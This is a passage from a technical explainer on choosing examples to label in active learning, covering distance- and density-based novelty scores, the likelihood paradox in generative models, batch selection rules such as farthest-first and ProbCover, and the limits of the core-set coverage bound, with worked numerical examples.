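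The learner's own hidden layer adapts to the task, but it changes whenever the network retrains, so developers have to recompute the features of the whole pool in every round. Kim and Shin (2022), in *In Defense of Core-set*, examined such a layer in a network trained on 3,000 randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They estimated the density around each unlabelled image from its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. Density had a correlation of −0.71 with the entropy of the network's prediction and −0.27 with its loss. Loss is the better test because it measures the network's error, while entropy measures only its uncertainty. The network tended to make larger errors on images in sparse regions, but the link was weak.

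Predicted probabilities reduce each frame to one number per class, so the distance between two frames depends on how much the model's predictions for them differ, regardless of how similar the frames look.

*Diversity-Based Active Learning* (Chilamkur and Hochbaum, 2026) compared several spaces for measuring distance, using Kennard and Stone's furthest-first rule, which computer scientists call greedy k-center. The learner was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, and the data were tables of measurements. One of the spaces came from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate the labelled classes. Another selection rule multiplied the distance between predicted probabilities by the entropy of the candidate's prediction. In the main small-budget test, each run began with 100 randomly chosen labelled examples and added 25 at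 a time up to 400. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 runs, in percent, for five of the 20 datasets.

| Dataset | Random selection | Raw features | LDA | Probabilities | Probabilities × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 91.7 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| Spambase | 92.7 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| EEG eye state | 74.9 | 70.8 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| Ringnorm | 93.1 | 73.5 | 86.2 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
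| Madelon | 58.9 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 56.8 | 56.7 |

Distances between predicted probabilities did better than random selection, raw features and LDA on 19 of the 20 datasets. Raw features did better than random selection on nine datasets, worse on nine and the same on two. Their worst result was on Ringnorm, which has two overlapping clouds of points, one about twice as wide as the other. This is probably because the points furthest from any labelled point nearly all belong to the wide cloud, so the narrow class gets too few labels.

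Madelon, a very noisy artificial dataset with two classes, was the exception. Random selection barely beat guessing there, and selecting by distances between probabilities did even worse. Chilamkur and Hochbaum explain that the forest had learned almost nothing from its first labels, so its probabilities and the distances between them were mostly noise. The same may happen in the first round of any project, when raw or pretrained features are safer.

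The other 19 results are weaker evidence for novelty than they look. A forest usually gives its own training examples probabilities close to 0 or 1. With two classes, the candidates furthest from those examples have probabilities near one half, and uncertainty sampling would select the same candidates. Chilamkur and Hochbaum did not include plain uncertainty sampling, so the gain may have little to do with covering the inputs.

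The size of the gain is also odd. On Spambase, the probability method scored 95.5% with 400 labels, which is higher than both the 94.7% it scored in a separate test with about 1,840 labels and the 95.3% scored by a forest trained on all the labels. In the larger test, it beat random selection by only 0.2 points. With larger budgets, raw features did best on Phoneme, which has five measured attributes, but only by 0.3 points.

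### Distance and density

Suppose each frame has a single feature, with labelled frames at 0, 1 and 2 and candidates at 3 and 10.

The simplest score is r_k(x), the distance from a candidate x to its k-th nearest labelled example. Suppose the labelled frames are at 0, 1 and 2, and the candidates are at 3 and 10. With k = 1, the candidates score 1 and 8. With k = 3, they score 3 and 10. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single stray label. If a frame at 20 is also labelled, a candidate at 21 is 1 away from its nearest label, just like the candidate at 3. But its second-nearest label is 19 away, compared with 2 for the candidate at 3. The better k depends on whether one label is enough to teach the system about the region around 20.

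Distance converts directly into an estimate of density:

density(x) = k / (n · V · r_k(x)^d)

Here n is the number of labelled examples, d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Only r_k differs between candidates, so ranking them from lowest to highest density gives the same order as ranking them from furthest to nearest.

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every labelled example and averages the heights of the bumps at x. With one feature and bumps shaped like bell curves of width h, the formula is

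density(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−(x − z)² / 2h²) / (h√(2π))

where the sum runs over the labelled examples z. If h is 1, the three bumps have heights of 0.242, 0.054 and 0.004 at the point 3, so the density there is about 0.10. At the point 10 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The two densities differ by a factor of about 60 trillion, while the nearest distances differ by a factor of eight. With a width of 3, the densities are 0.104 and 0.0019, a ratio of only 54. The size of a kernel density therefore depends heavily on the chosen width, and a threshold that works at one width can be useless at another.

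Far from all the labelled examples, kernel density ranks candidates much as nearest distance does, because the nearest example's bump contributes almost the whole sum. Closer in, the density also depends on how many labelled examples are nearby. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to zero about 15 widths from the nearest labelled example, so the most novel candidates all tie. Computing the logarithm of the density directly avoids this.

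A Gaussian mixture replaces the separate bumps with a few broad ones:

density(x) = Σ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Each component j has a weight πⱼ, a centre μⱼ and a covariance Σⱼ, which describes its width and shape. A single Gaussian fitted to the labels 0, 1 and 2 gives densities of 0.024 and 2 × 10⁻²⁷ at the two candidates. Using too few components can make the measure of novelty badly wrong. If the labels were at 0, 1, 2, 18, 19 and 20, a single Gaussian would have its centre at 10, and the empty spot there would count as the least novel of all. Having many dimensions also causes problems, because one covariance over 512 features has 131,328 separate entries, far too many to estimate from 1,000 labels unless the developers restrict its shape.

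### Random network distillation

Random network distillation measures novelty without storing the labelled examples. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed it for agents exploring video games, where an agent sees most states at most once and counting visits is therefore not straightforward. It uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The developers train the predictor network g to reproduce the target's output on the labelled inputs, and the score is the error that remains:

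novelty(x) = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output has no meaning in itself, but training has fitted the predictor to it only near the labelled inputs, so the error should be larger for unfamiliar inputs. The method does not use the labels.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed. The more examples of the other digit they included, the lower the error on new images of it. Error can also be high because the predictor's target is random or because the predictor is too simple to reproduce it. The target network's fixed weights make its output deterministic, and giving both networks the same design keeps the predictor from being too simple.

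Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, the predictor's expected error is proportional to the variance in the predictions of an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The scores from a predictor with K outputs have the same distribution as the variance across K + 1 networks, apart from a constant factor.

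In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, ensemble disagreement often picked out hard objects instead of rare ones. This could not happen in Zanger and colleagues' infinite-width limit, where the ensemble's variance depends on where the training inputs lie and not on their labels. Networks in that limit do not learn new features during training, but real detectors do, so labels can affect where the detectors disagree.

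The scores are hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that the error is a distance with no fixed unit, and that no formula gives how fast it falls as similar inputs accumulate. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the method needs a well-initialised random network, and its signal fades as the predictor learns to match the target everywhere. Ranking candidates within a single round avoids most of these problems, but using a fixed threshold does not. This matters when the error determines whether to ask an expert, as in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024).

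Burda and colleagues also had to rescale the inputs, because a frozen random network cannot adapt to their scale and may give almost the same output for all of them. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) adds that seemingly small choices in setting up the random network and training the predictor can substantially change the results.

### Cost and choice of estimator

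Comparing two million frames with 1,000 labelled ones over 512 features takes about 10¹² multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. Measuring density in the whole pool means comparing every frame with every other, which takes about 2,000 times as much work. Kim and Shin reduced this work by training a small extra layer that produces shorter feature vectors. They then used a hashing method to group similar vectors, and compared only vectors in the same or neighbouring groups. This misses some true neighbours, so the density is approximate.

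Another shortcut is an index that finds approximate nearest neighbours without checking every example. Jha, Leplat and Phan (2025), in *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training*, built one for 7,473 mathematics problems in 0.02 hours on a graphics processor, while training the model took 3.5 hours.

| Estimator | Score at 3 | Score at 10 | Work per candidate | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
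| Distance to nearest label | 1 | 8 | Compare with each label or search an index | Most projects with thousands of labels |
| Kernel density, width 1 | 0.10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Compare with each label | A few dimensions, when the number of nearby labels matters |
| Single Gaussian | 0.024 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | Compare with each component | Compact groups with many examples in each |
| Random network distillation | Depends on the networks | Depends on the networks | Run two networks | Labelled sets too large to store or search |

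Random network distillation requires training a predictor, but its computation per candidate does not grow with the labelled set. With only 1,000 labels, measuring distance takes less computation and is easier to check, because a developer can look at the nearest labelled frame and see whether it is similar.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The points x = 0.01 and x = 0.81 then have the same density. If the developers record y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2x), which is 50 at the first point and 0.62 at the second. If they record the square root of x, the densities are 0.2 and 1.8. All three versions hold the same information, since each can be calculated from the others. Yet a rule that labels the lowest-density point first would produce a tie using x, select the second point using x², and select the first using the square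 root.

The general formula for one feature is

density of y = density of x / |dy/dx|

Stretching a region lowers the density of the points in it, and squeezing the region raises it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, used this effect to show that density can fail to identify anomalies even when it is known perfectly. For almost any ranking of the points, some reversible change of coordinates produces densities in that order. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Camera settings, image processing and resizing all change the coordinates, so they could mislead a density rule even though nobody is likely to choose features for that purpose.

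Le Lan and Dinh also built an image in which about one pixel in 1,000 is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The white pixels stand out to a person, but they are almost identical, so they occupy a tiny region of colour space and have the same density as the black ones. Pelleg and Moore's rule missed the small circle for a similar reason.

Distances also depend on the choice of coordinates. The points 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from a labeled example at 0.5, but after squaring all the coordinates, their distances from it are 0.24 and 0.56.

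Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing one density by another. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In active learning, a natural choice is to divide the density of the pool by the density of the labelled examples. This ratio is high where there are many unlabelled frames and few labelled ones. However, choosing examples where the ratio is high eventually matches the labelled set's proportions to the pool's.

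Coverage requires choosing coordinates, because labelled examples spaced evenly in x are not spaced evenly in x². The bound on error for similar inputs suggests using coordinates in which equal steps change the correct output by about the same amount. For a car approaching a flood, an extra ten centimetres of water matters much more near the depth at which the car should stop than at a depth of two metres.

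### The densest point may be unlike any example

A point can have high density without resembling the data. In a Gaussian with 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the centre is the densest point, about 10¹¹¹ times as dense as a typical sample. Yet almost every sample is about 22.6 units (the square root of 512) from the centre. If the features were pixel values, the centre would be a blurred average of all the images and would look like none of them.

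Using the distance to the nearest labelled example doesn't solve this. Two typical samples are about 32 units apart, so a typical labelled example is closer to the centre than to another typical sample. Both measures would rate the average image as less novel than a typical one.

Typicality tests address the problem by treating a point as familiar only when its log density is close to the average for the data. They would flag the centre, because its log density is far above that average. Le Lan and Dinh show that these tests still depend on the choice of coordinates, and the tests have had mixed success with images.

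### Generative models that preferred unfamiliar images

A deep generative model learns the distribution of its training data, usually to produce similar examples. Some can also compute the density of any input, called its likelihood. These models seemed a powerful way to apply Bishop's 1994 proposal to images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model could assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind it was trained on. They trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. A normalizing flow converts images reversibly into points from a simple distribution and calculates their density with the change-of-coordinates formula. The result is often given in bits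 per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. A rule that labelled the least likely images first would have labelled most of the CIFAR-10 images before reaching the house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. The effect was not symmetrical, since a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than images of house numbers. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced the effect with flows trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces.

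Later researchers offered several explanations. One begins with an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derived. If P is the distribution of familiar images, Q that of unfamiliar ones and p the model, the average log likelihood of the familiar images minus that of the unfamiliar ones equals

D(Q ‖ p) − D(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is entropy, here a measure of how varied a distribution is. Even a model that fits P perfectly can favour unfamiliar images if they are much less varied than the familiar ones. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, so their entropy is lower.

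Kim and Yoon (2026) tested this explanation in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* by adding random noise to the house-number images, which raises their entropy. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of just over 0.01 was enough for the likelihood to separate the noisy images almost perfectly from CIFAR-10.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argued that a flow never generates the unfamiliar images to which it assigns high likelihoods because those images lie in regions of very small volume. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so such a region can have a high density but contain almost no probability. A strip that holds a millionth of the probability in a billionth of the volume is 1,000 times as dense as the average. Simple images vary in fewer directions,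 so they can occupy very thin regions. Kamkari and colleagues therefore treated an image as familiar only if it had a high likelihood and many local directions of variation.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, their method raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 against house numbers, but only from 0.391 to 0.655 against faces.

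Researchers still disagree about the cause. Kamkari and colleagues think it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whereas Le Lan and Dinh point out that the slightest noise makes the two distributions overlap. *Resultant* (2024) calls the failure unresolved.

A popular remedy is to divide the likelihood by the likelihood under a second model that represents unfamiliar data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) traces this method through several earlier papers. Kim and Yoon compared the likelihood ratio and a typicality test with a much simpler score, the similarity between an image and the closest stored training image. They measured similarity in the embedding of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives AUROC.

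| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Typicality | Closest stored image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.026 | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.363 | 0.989 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.880 | 0.972 | 0.770 | 0.945 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.979 | 0.087 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

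The likelihood ratio fixes the best-known failure but does badly on the last pair, where plain likelihood works. Similarity to the closest stored image is the only measure that scores high on every pair. Kim and Yoon's own method uses this similarity to decide how much noise to add before calculating the likelihood, and they do not claim that their method beats similarity alone.

Nearest-neighbor distance in a good embedding is therefore a better starting point for choosing what to label than the likelihood of raw pixels. However, the comparison was easy, because house numbers are much easier to tell from animals than a flooded road is from a wet one. The embedding also had the advantage of earlier training on photographs.

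### Features that merge different inputs

A feature space can put two inputs at the same point even though they need different outputs. The distance between them is then zero, so the bound K · d(x, z) on the difference between their correct outputs is also zero for any K. Once one input has a label, no distance or density calculated from those features can show that the other needs one.

Dimension reduction can cause this. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, without using labels. If brightness varies much more than water depth across the frames, it may keep brightness and discard depth. LDA uses labels, but only for classes that already have them. If only dry and wet roads are labelled, it keeps the single direction that best separates them, so a flood that differs in some other direction will land among the dry or wet frames. Chilamkur and Hochbaum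 add that when a linear projection cannot separate the classes, LDA squeezes them into one tight cluster, which leaves greedy k-center only small distances to choose by.

A network's hidden layer has a similar weakness, because learning to separate the labelled classes doesn't require it to preserve other differences. Predicted probabilities are the most likely to lose these differences. If the network gives both a wet road and a flood a 0.98 probability of being wet, the distance between them can be almost zero.

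Measuring rarity within topics is a partial remedy. Jha and colleagues use it in a method that combines several measures of an example's value. They first calculate an example's average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding, written s, which measures rarity in the pool. Then they compare it with other examples on the same topic:

rarity within the topic = (s − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s for that topic. They also describe a version that uses the median and the interquartile range, with extreme scores cut off, so that a few outliers do not dominate.

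Suppose the average neighbour distance is 1.0 for motorway frames, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3.0 for mountain roads, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A flooded motorway frame has a distance of 1.4, and an ordinary mountain frame has 3.0. The mountain frame ranks first by raw distance. But if we score each frame by how many standard deviations it is above its topic's average, the flooded frame scores 4 and the mountain frame 0. The flooded frame now ranks first, even though its difference from other motorway frames is small on the scale of the whole pool.

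If the embedding gives the flooded frame exactly the same features as a wet one, this can help only when the topics come from another source, such as weather records or a person's notes. Clustering the same embedding will put both frames in the same topic.

The correction also removes any advantage for an example that is ordinary within a rare topic. Jha and colleagues intend this, but a project seeking coverage may need labels from that topic more than from any other. Their method can compensate by giving each topic its own share of the labeling budget. If those shares are proportional to topic size, the selected examples have the same mix of topics as the data, with a preference for unusual examples within each topic.

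There is little evidence yet on how much the correction helps. On a news dataset with four categories, the full method reached 94.0% accuracy using a quarter of the training data, compared with 93.4% for a score based on diversity alone. Greedy k-center reached only 35.0% with the same amount of data. With a twentieth of the data it reached 25.0%, which is no better than guessing. Jha and colleagues take this as a sign that geometry alone is not enough for classification, though such poor results could also come from a fault in how they ran greedy k-center. They did not test their own method without the within-topic step, so it is unknown how much of the 0.6-point gain comes from that step.

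## Choosing a batch of examples

A novelty score ranks examples one at a time, but developers usually send people hundreds of examples to label at once. Labeling the highest-scoring examples wastes labels, because similar examples have similar scores. Suppose all forty flood frames come from four seconds of one drive. They all score high, so the ranking selects all forty, although a few might have been enough.

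Suppose a pool contains seven examples with one feature each, whose values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 30, and the developers can label three. If they rank the examples by mean distance to their two nearest neighbours, the scores are 1.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 4, 4.5 and 19.5, so they label 30, 11 and 10. Two of these, 10 and 11, are near-duplicates, and none come from the largest group, 0 to 3. Ranking once by distance from existing labels doesn't help. If 1 is already labelled, the top three are again 30, 11 and 10.

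Sener and Savarese attributed the poor results of older selection rules on deep networks to similarity within batches. One rule they tested used the hidden labels, which would be unavailable in practice, to sample images in proportion to the network's true loss on them. It still did worse than random selection. When they plotted 1,000 images that this rule had chosen, large parts of the feature space contained none.

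The remedy is to update the scores after every pick. Uncertainty scores can't be updated properly until someone has labelled the example and retrained the network. Distances can be updated without labels, so a distance-based rule can choose a whole batch, one example at a time, before anyone labels it.

### Farthest-first selection

Farthest-first selection, or greedy k-center, is the rule that Kennard and Stone used for planning experiments:

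1. Record each pool example's distance to its nearest labelled example.
2. Select the example with the largest recorded distance.
3. Measure every example's distance to the new pick, and lower the recorded distance wherever the new one is smaller.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

If the first pick from the pool of seven is 1, the next is 30, the farthest example at a distance of 29. The example at 11 is then 10 from its nearest pick and the example at 10 is 9 from its nearest, so the rule selects 11. That leaves the example at 10 only 1 from a pick. The covering radius, which is the largest distance from any pool example to its nearest selected one, is 29 after the first pick, 10 after the second and 2 after the third.

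The same procedure works with other distances. *Adaptive Active Learning for Regression via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version for numerical outputs that compares the model's prediction for a candidate with the labels already gathered. In *Improving greedy core-set configurations for active learning with uncertainty-scaled distances*, Li and Rudzicz (2022) scale the distances by the model's uncertainty.

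A related rule, k-means++, picks each example at random, with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest example already picked. If the first pick is at 1, the example at 30 has an 82% chance of being next, and the examples at 10 and 11 have a combined chance of about 18%.

A single outlier can determine the covering radius, so Sener and Savarese also used a version that may leave up to one in 10,000 examples uncovered. In the driving pool of two million frames, that limit would be 200 frames, enough to leave out all forty floods.

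### Sampling in inverse proportion to density

Another approach is to draw examples at random, each with probability proportional to 1/density, using the pool's density at that example. The number of pool examples in a small region is proportional to the region's density times its volume. Weighting by 1/density cancels the density, so the expected number of draws from the region is proportional to its volume. On average, the sample is spread evenly over the part of feature space that the pool occupies.

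With one feature, the distance to nearby neighbours is roughly proportional to 1/density, so the seven scores above can serve as weights. The first draw then has a 59% chance of being 30, a 26% chance of being one of the middle pair, and a 15% chance of being one of the group of four. Using the square roots of the weights instead gives each of the three groups about a one-third chance.

The weights become extreme when there are many features, because 1/density grows as the neighbour distance raised to the power of the number of dimensions. If the same neighbour distances occurred in ten dimensions, the example at 30 would have over two million times the weight of the one at 11. Independent draws can also select near-duplicates. But the developers know each example's chance of selection, so they can later use importance weighting to estimate average error over the pool.

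### Covering the pool with balls

Yehuda and colleagues' ProbCover fixes a radius δ and tries to place as many pool examples as possible within δ of a selected one. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, give this procedure:

1. For each pool example, list all the examples within δ of it. These form its ball.
2. Mark every example within δ of an existing label as covered.
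3. Select the example whose ball contains the most uncovered examples.
4. Mark those examples as covered, and repeat step 3 until the batch is full.

With δ = 1.5, the balls around 1 and 2 each contain three examples, and no other ball contains more. Suppose the rule picks 1. The balls around 10 and 11 now contain two uncovered examples each, so it picks 10. These two picks cover five of the seven examples, whereas farthest-first covers only four by picking 1 and 30.

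Farthest-first covers every example and tries to make the radius small, while ball coverage fixes the radius and allows some examples to be left out. Ball coverage therefore depends partly on how common each kind of input is in the pool. If only forty of two million frames show floods, covering them adds at most forty to the count, so a thousand balls may all go to larger groups and leave the flood frames uncovered.

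The ball's sharp edge causes a different problem. After picking 1 and 10, the rule gives equal value to covering 3 or 30, since either adds one example, even though 3 is only 2 away from a pick and 30 is 20 away.

MaxHerding, from Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, replaces the ball with a similarity k that falls gradually with distance. The gain from a candidate x is

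gain(x) = (1/N) Σ max(k(u, x) − c(u), 0)

where the sum runs over the N pool examples u, and c(u) is the similarity between u and its closest selected example. The rule selects the candidate with the largest gain, updates c, and repeats. A common choice is k(u, x) = exp(−‖u − x‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets the width. If k is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside, MaxHerding is identical to ProbCover.

With σ = 1, MaxHerding also starts with 1 and 10. Its third pick is 30, which adds 1 to the sum. The example at 3 would add only 0.86, because it already has a similarity of 0.14 to the pick at 1.

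### Drawing equally from clusters

The developers can also divide the pool into clusters and label the same number of examples from each. K-means, the usual clustering method, puts each example in the cluster with the nearest centre and moves each centre to reduce the squared distances to its examples. With three clusters, it groups the seven examples as 0–3, 10–11 and 30.

Drawing equally from each cluster gives small clusters as many labels as large ones, whereas drawing in proportion to cluster size would match the pool's proportions. TypiClust labels the example in each cluster with the smallest average distance to its nearest neighbours. When the average is taken over two neighbours, it selects 10, 30 and either 1 or 2.

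| Rule | Picks | Examples within 1.5 of a pick | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank once by neighbour distance | 30, 11, 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Farthest-first from 1 | 1, 30, 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Balls of radius 1.5 | 1, 10, then a tie | 6 | 2 or 20 |
| MaxHerding, width 1 | 1, 10, 30 | 6 | 2 |
| One from each of three clusters | 1, 10, 30 | 6 | 2 |

With three labels, all the rules that account for earlier picks cover six examples. They differ more when labels are scarce.

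### Sener and Savarese's bound

Sener and Savarese justified farthest-first selection with a theorem about the average loss of the trained network. They divided its expected loss on new inputs into three parts: the loss on the labelled examples, the gap between that and the loss on the whole pool, and the gap between the pool and new inputs. Their method addresses the gap between the labelled examples and the pool. With probability at least 1 − γ, under the theorem's assumptions,

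|average loss on pool − average loss on labelled set| ≤ δ(K₁ + K₂LC) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n)

Here δ is the covering radius, n is the size of the pool, C is the number of classes and L is the largest possible loss. K₁ limits how fast the loss can change with distance, and K₂ does the same for the probability of each class.

The proof compares each pool example with a labelled example that has zero loss and is at most δ away. Moving a distance δ can raise the loss by at most K₁δ. It can also change the probability of each of the C classes by up to K₂δ, and each such change adds at most L times its size to the expected loss. The square-root term accounts for randomness in the pool's labels, and is below 0.001 for two million frames if L is 1 and γ is 0.05.

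The number of labels does not appear in the bound, so another label lowers the bound only if it reduces the covering radius. The proof also limits the expected loss at every pool example, not just the average, so the limit on the average would still hold if the pool examples occurred in different proportions in use. This is a reason to care about the largest distance when the operating distribution may shift.

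The theorem's assumptions are hard to satisfy in a deep network:

- **Smooth loss.** Sener and Savarese proved that a convolutional network's loss is smooth if the loss is the distance between the predicted and correct class probabilities. Their constant is (√(C − 1)/C) · α^m for a network with m layers, where α limits the total size of the weights entering any neuron. With ten classes, 16 layers and α = 2, it is about 20,000, which makes the bound useless unless δ is tiny. They trained their networks with cross-entropy, which the proof doesn't cover and which has no largest value L. They also measured distances in features from the network before it retrained, and the new network's loss may change sharply between inputs that the old one placed close together.
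- **Zero training loss.** Large networks can often fit their labelled examples almost perfectly, but cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero. Heavy regularisation or an early end to training can leave much more loss.
- **Clean labels.** Zero loss on the labels people happened to give is not enough if another person might have labelled the same image differently. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, gives a simple counterexample. Every input has an even chance of belonging to either of two classes, and the model always predicts the class of its single labelled example. Its training loss is zero and all the functions are perfectly smooth, so the bound reduces to its square-root term. Yet the model is wrong on about half the pool.

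The class probabilities must also change smoothly, so K₂ has to be very large if wet and flooded roads are close together in feature space.

Equilbey calculated how small the radius would need to be for the bound to fall below the largest possible loss. If every image has one correct label, K₂ is at least 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest distance between two pool images from different classes. The radius must then be less than Δ/C. In a pool of 2,000 handwritten digits, compared by their pixels, Δ/C was 0.38. The two closest images were 1.45 apart, so getting the radius below 0.38 would require labelling the whole pool.

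Equilbey shows that a closer analysis can remove the factor C when the labelled examples have unambiguous labels. The radius must still be less than Δ, which farthest-first selection achieved only after labelling 89.5% of the digits. At that radius, copying the nearest label already classifies every pool image correctly. Removing C also undermines Sener and Savarese's explanation that their method worked less well with 100 classes than with ten because the bound grows with the number of classes.

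A bound too loose to use as a forecast can still rank selections correctly, so Equilbey tested whether a smaller radius went with a smaller loss gap or a lower test error, and found that it did not consistently do so. On the digits' raw pixels, farthest-first had the smallest radius but a higher error than random selection, though farthest-first had the lower error with a small network that was retrained each round. These tests used at most 148 labels, so the results may not apply to large networks trained on thousands.

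The average distance to the nearest label may be a better guide. Chilamkur and Hochbaum report a version of the bound that replaces δ with this average, which is never larger than δ. Greedy k-medoids selects whichever example most reduces the average, and it beat random selection on both image pools in Equilbey's tests. On the pool of seven, starting from 1, it would choose 30 next, because that lowers the total distance by 29, while choosing 11 would lower it by 28. If the pool had one more example at 11, it would choose 11 instead. However, a low average protects against errors only when the learner meets examples in the same proportions as in the pool, and rare examples can remain far from any label.

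### What the approximation guarantees promise

No known efficient method finds the smallest possible covering radius for every pool, but farthest-first selection always gets within a factor of two. To see why, suppose that after b picks, the farthest remaining example is at distance r from its nearest selected or labelled example. That example and the b picks make b + 1 points, each at least r from the others and from every previously labelled example. For any choice of b examples, either one of these points is nearest to a previously labelled example, at least r away, or two of them share the same nearest pick. Two points at least r apart cannot both be less than r/2 from the same pick, so no choice can achieve a radius below r/2.

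The factor can reach two. If the pool is 0, 1 and 2, with only one pick allowed, picking 0 gives a radius of 2, while picking 1 would give a radius of 1. Chilamkur and Hochbaum note that guaranteeing any smaller factor is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

The guarantee does not cover accuracy. Suppose 0–3 are dry roads, 10 and 11 are wet, and 30 is flooded. With two labels, the smallest possible radius is 8, achieved by labelling 3 and 30. Copying the nearest label then gets both wet roads wrong. Labelling 1 and 10 gives a radius of 20 but gets only the flooded road wrong. Which choice is better depends on how much harm each error does.

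Evidence is mixed on whether a smaller radius justifies the extra computation. Sener and Savarese used an exact solver to find a smaller radius than farthest-first did, and gained slightly in accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Chilamkur and Hochbaum cite tests by Bodine and Hochbaum in which the exact solution did worse than farthest-first.

Choosing b balls greedily covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the examples that the best b balls would cover. If the best b balls would cover 10,000 pool examples, the greedy choice covers at least 6,300. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) credits the result to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. At each step, call the difference between the best total and the greedy total so far the shortfall. The best b balls together cover at least that many examples that the greedy choice has not yet covered, so at least one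 of them covers 1/b of the shortfall or more. The greedy rule picks the ball that adds the most new examples, so it reduces the shortfall by at least that fraction. After b steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/b)^b of the best total, which is less than 1/e.

In practice, greedy coverage can be much closer to the best possible coverage. With six examples at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a radius of 1, the balls around 1 and 4 cover all six. The greedy rule may pick 2 first, because the ball around 2 also covers three examples, and then its two picks together cover only five.

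The same guarantee applies to MaxHerding's smooth measure. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) proves it for greedy k-medoids too, but there it applies to the reduction in total distance, not the distance that remains. Neither this guarantee nor the factor of two ensures accuracy. A ball may contain several classes, and even the best 1,000 balls may cover only a small part of the pool. The 63% also refers to overall coverage, so a rule can meet it without covering any floods.

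### Running costs and large pools

Farthest-first selection takes little computation because each pick requires only one pass through the pool. Choosing 1,000 frames takes about as much computation as comparing the driving pool once with 1,000 labelled frames, and the recorded distances take up a few megabytes. For a pool of 50,000 images, 10,000 existing labels and a batch of 5,000, Sener and Savarese needed 104 seconds to calculate all the distances and two seconds to run the greedy rule. Their exact solver took another 244 seconds.

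Ball coverage requires finding every pair of examples within δ of each other. Yehuda and colleagues did this for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. They stored only these pairs, an average of 24 per image, and needed 12 gigabytes, whereas a full table of distances would have filled more than six terabytes. Selecting 1,000 images took another 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. Finding the pairs in the driving pool would take about half an hour by the same arithmetic.

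MaxHerding needs more computation on large pools, because every candidate has some similarity to every other example. A pool of two million frames has 4 × 10¹² similarities. Developers can avoid recalculating most of the gains at each step, since a candidate's gain can only fall as the batch grows. If a candidate's old gain is below another's current gain, it cannot be the best choice. Bae and colleagues found that a slower method, which revises the whole batch instead of adding one example at a time, took more than ten times as long and was only slightly more accurate at best.

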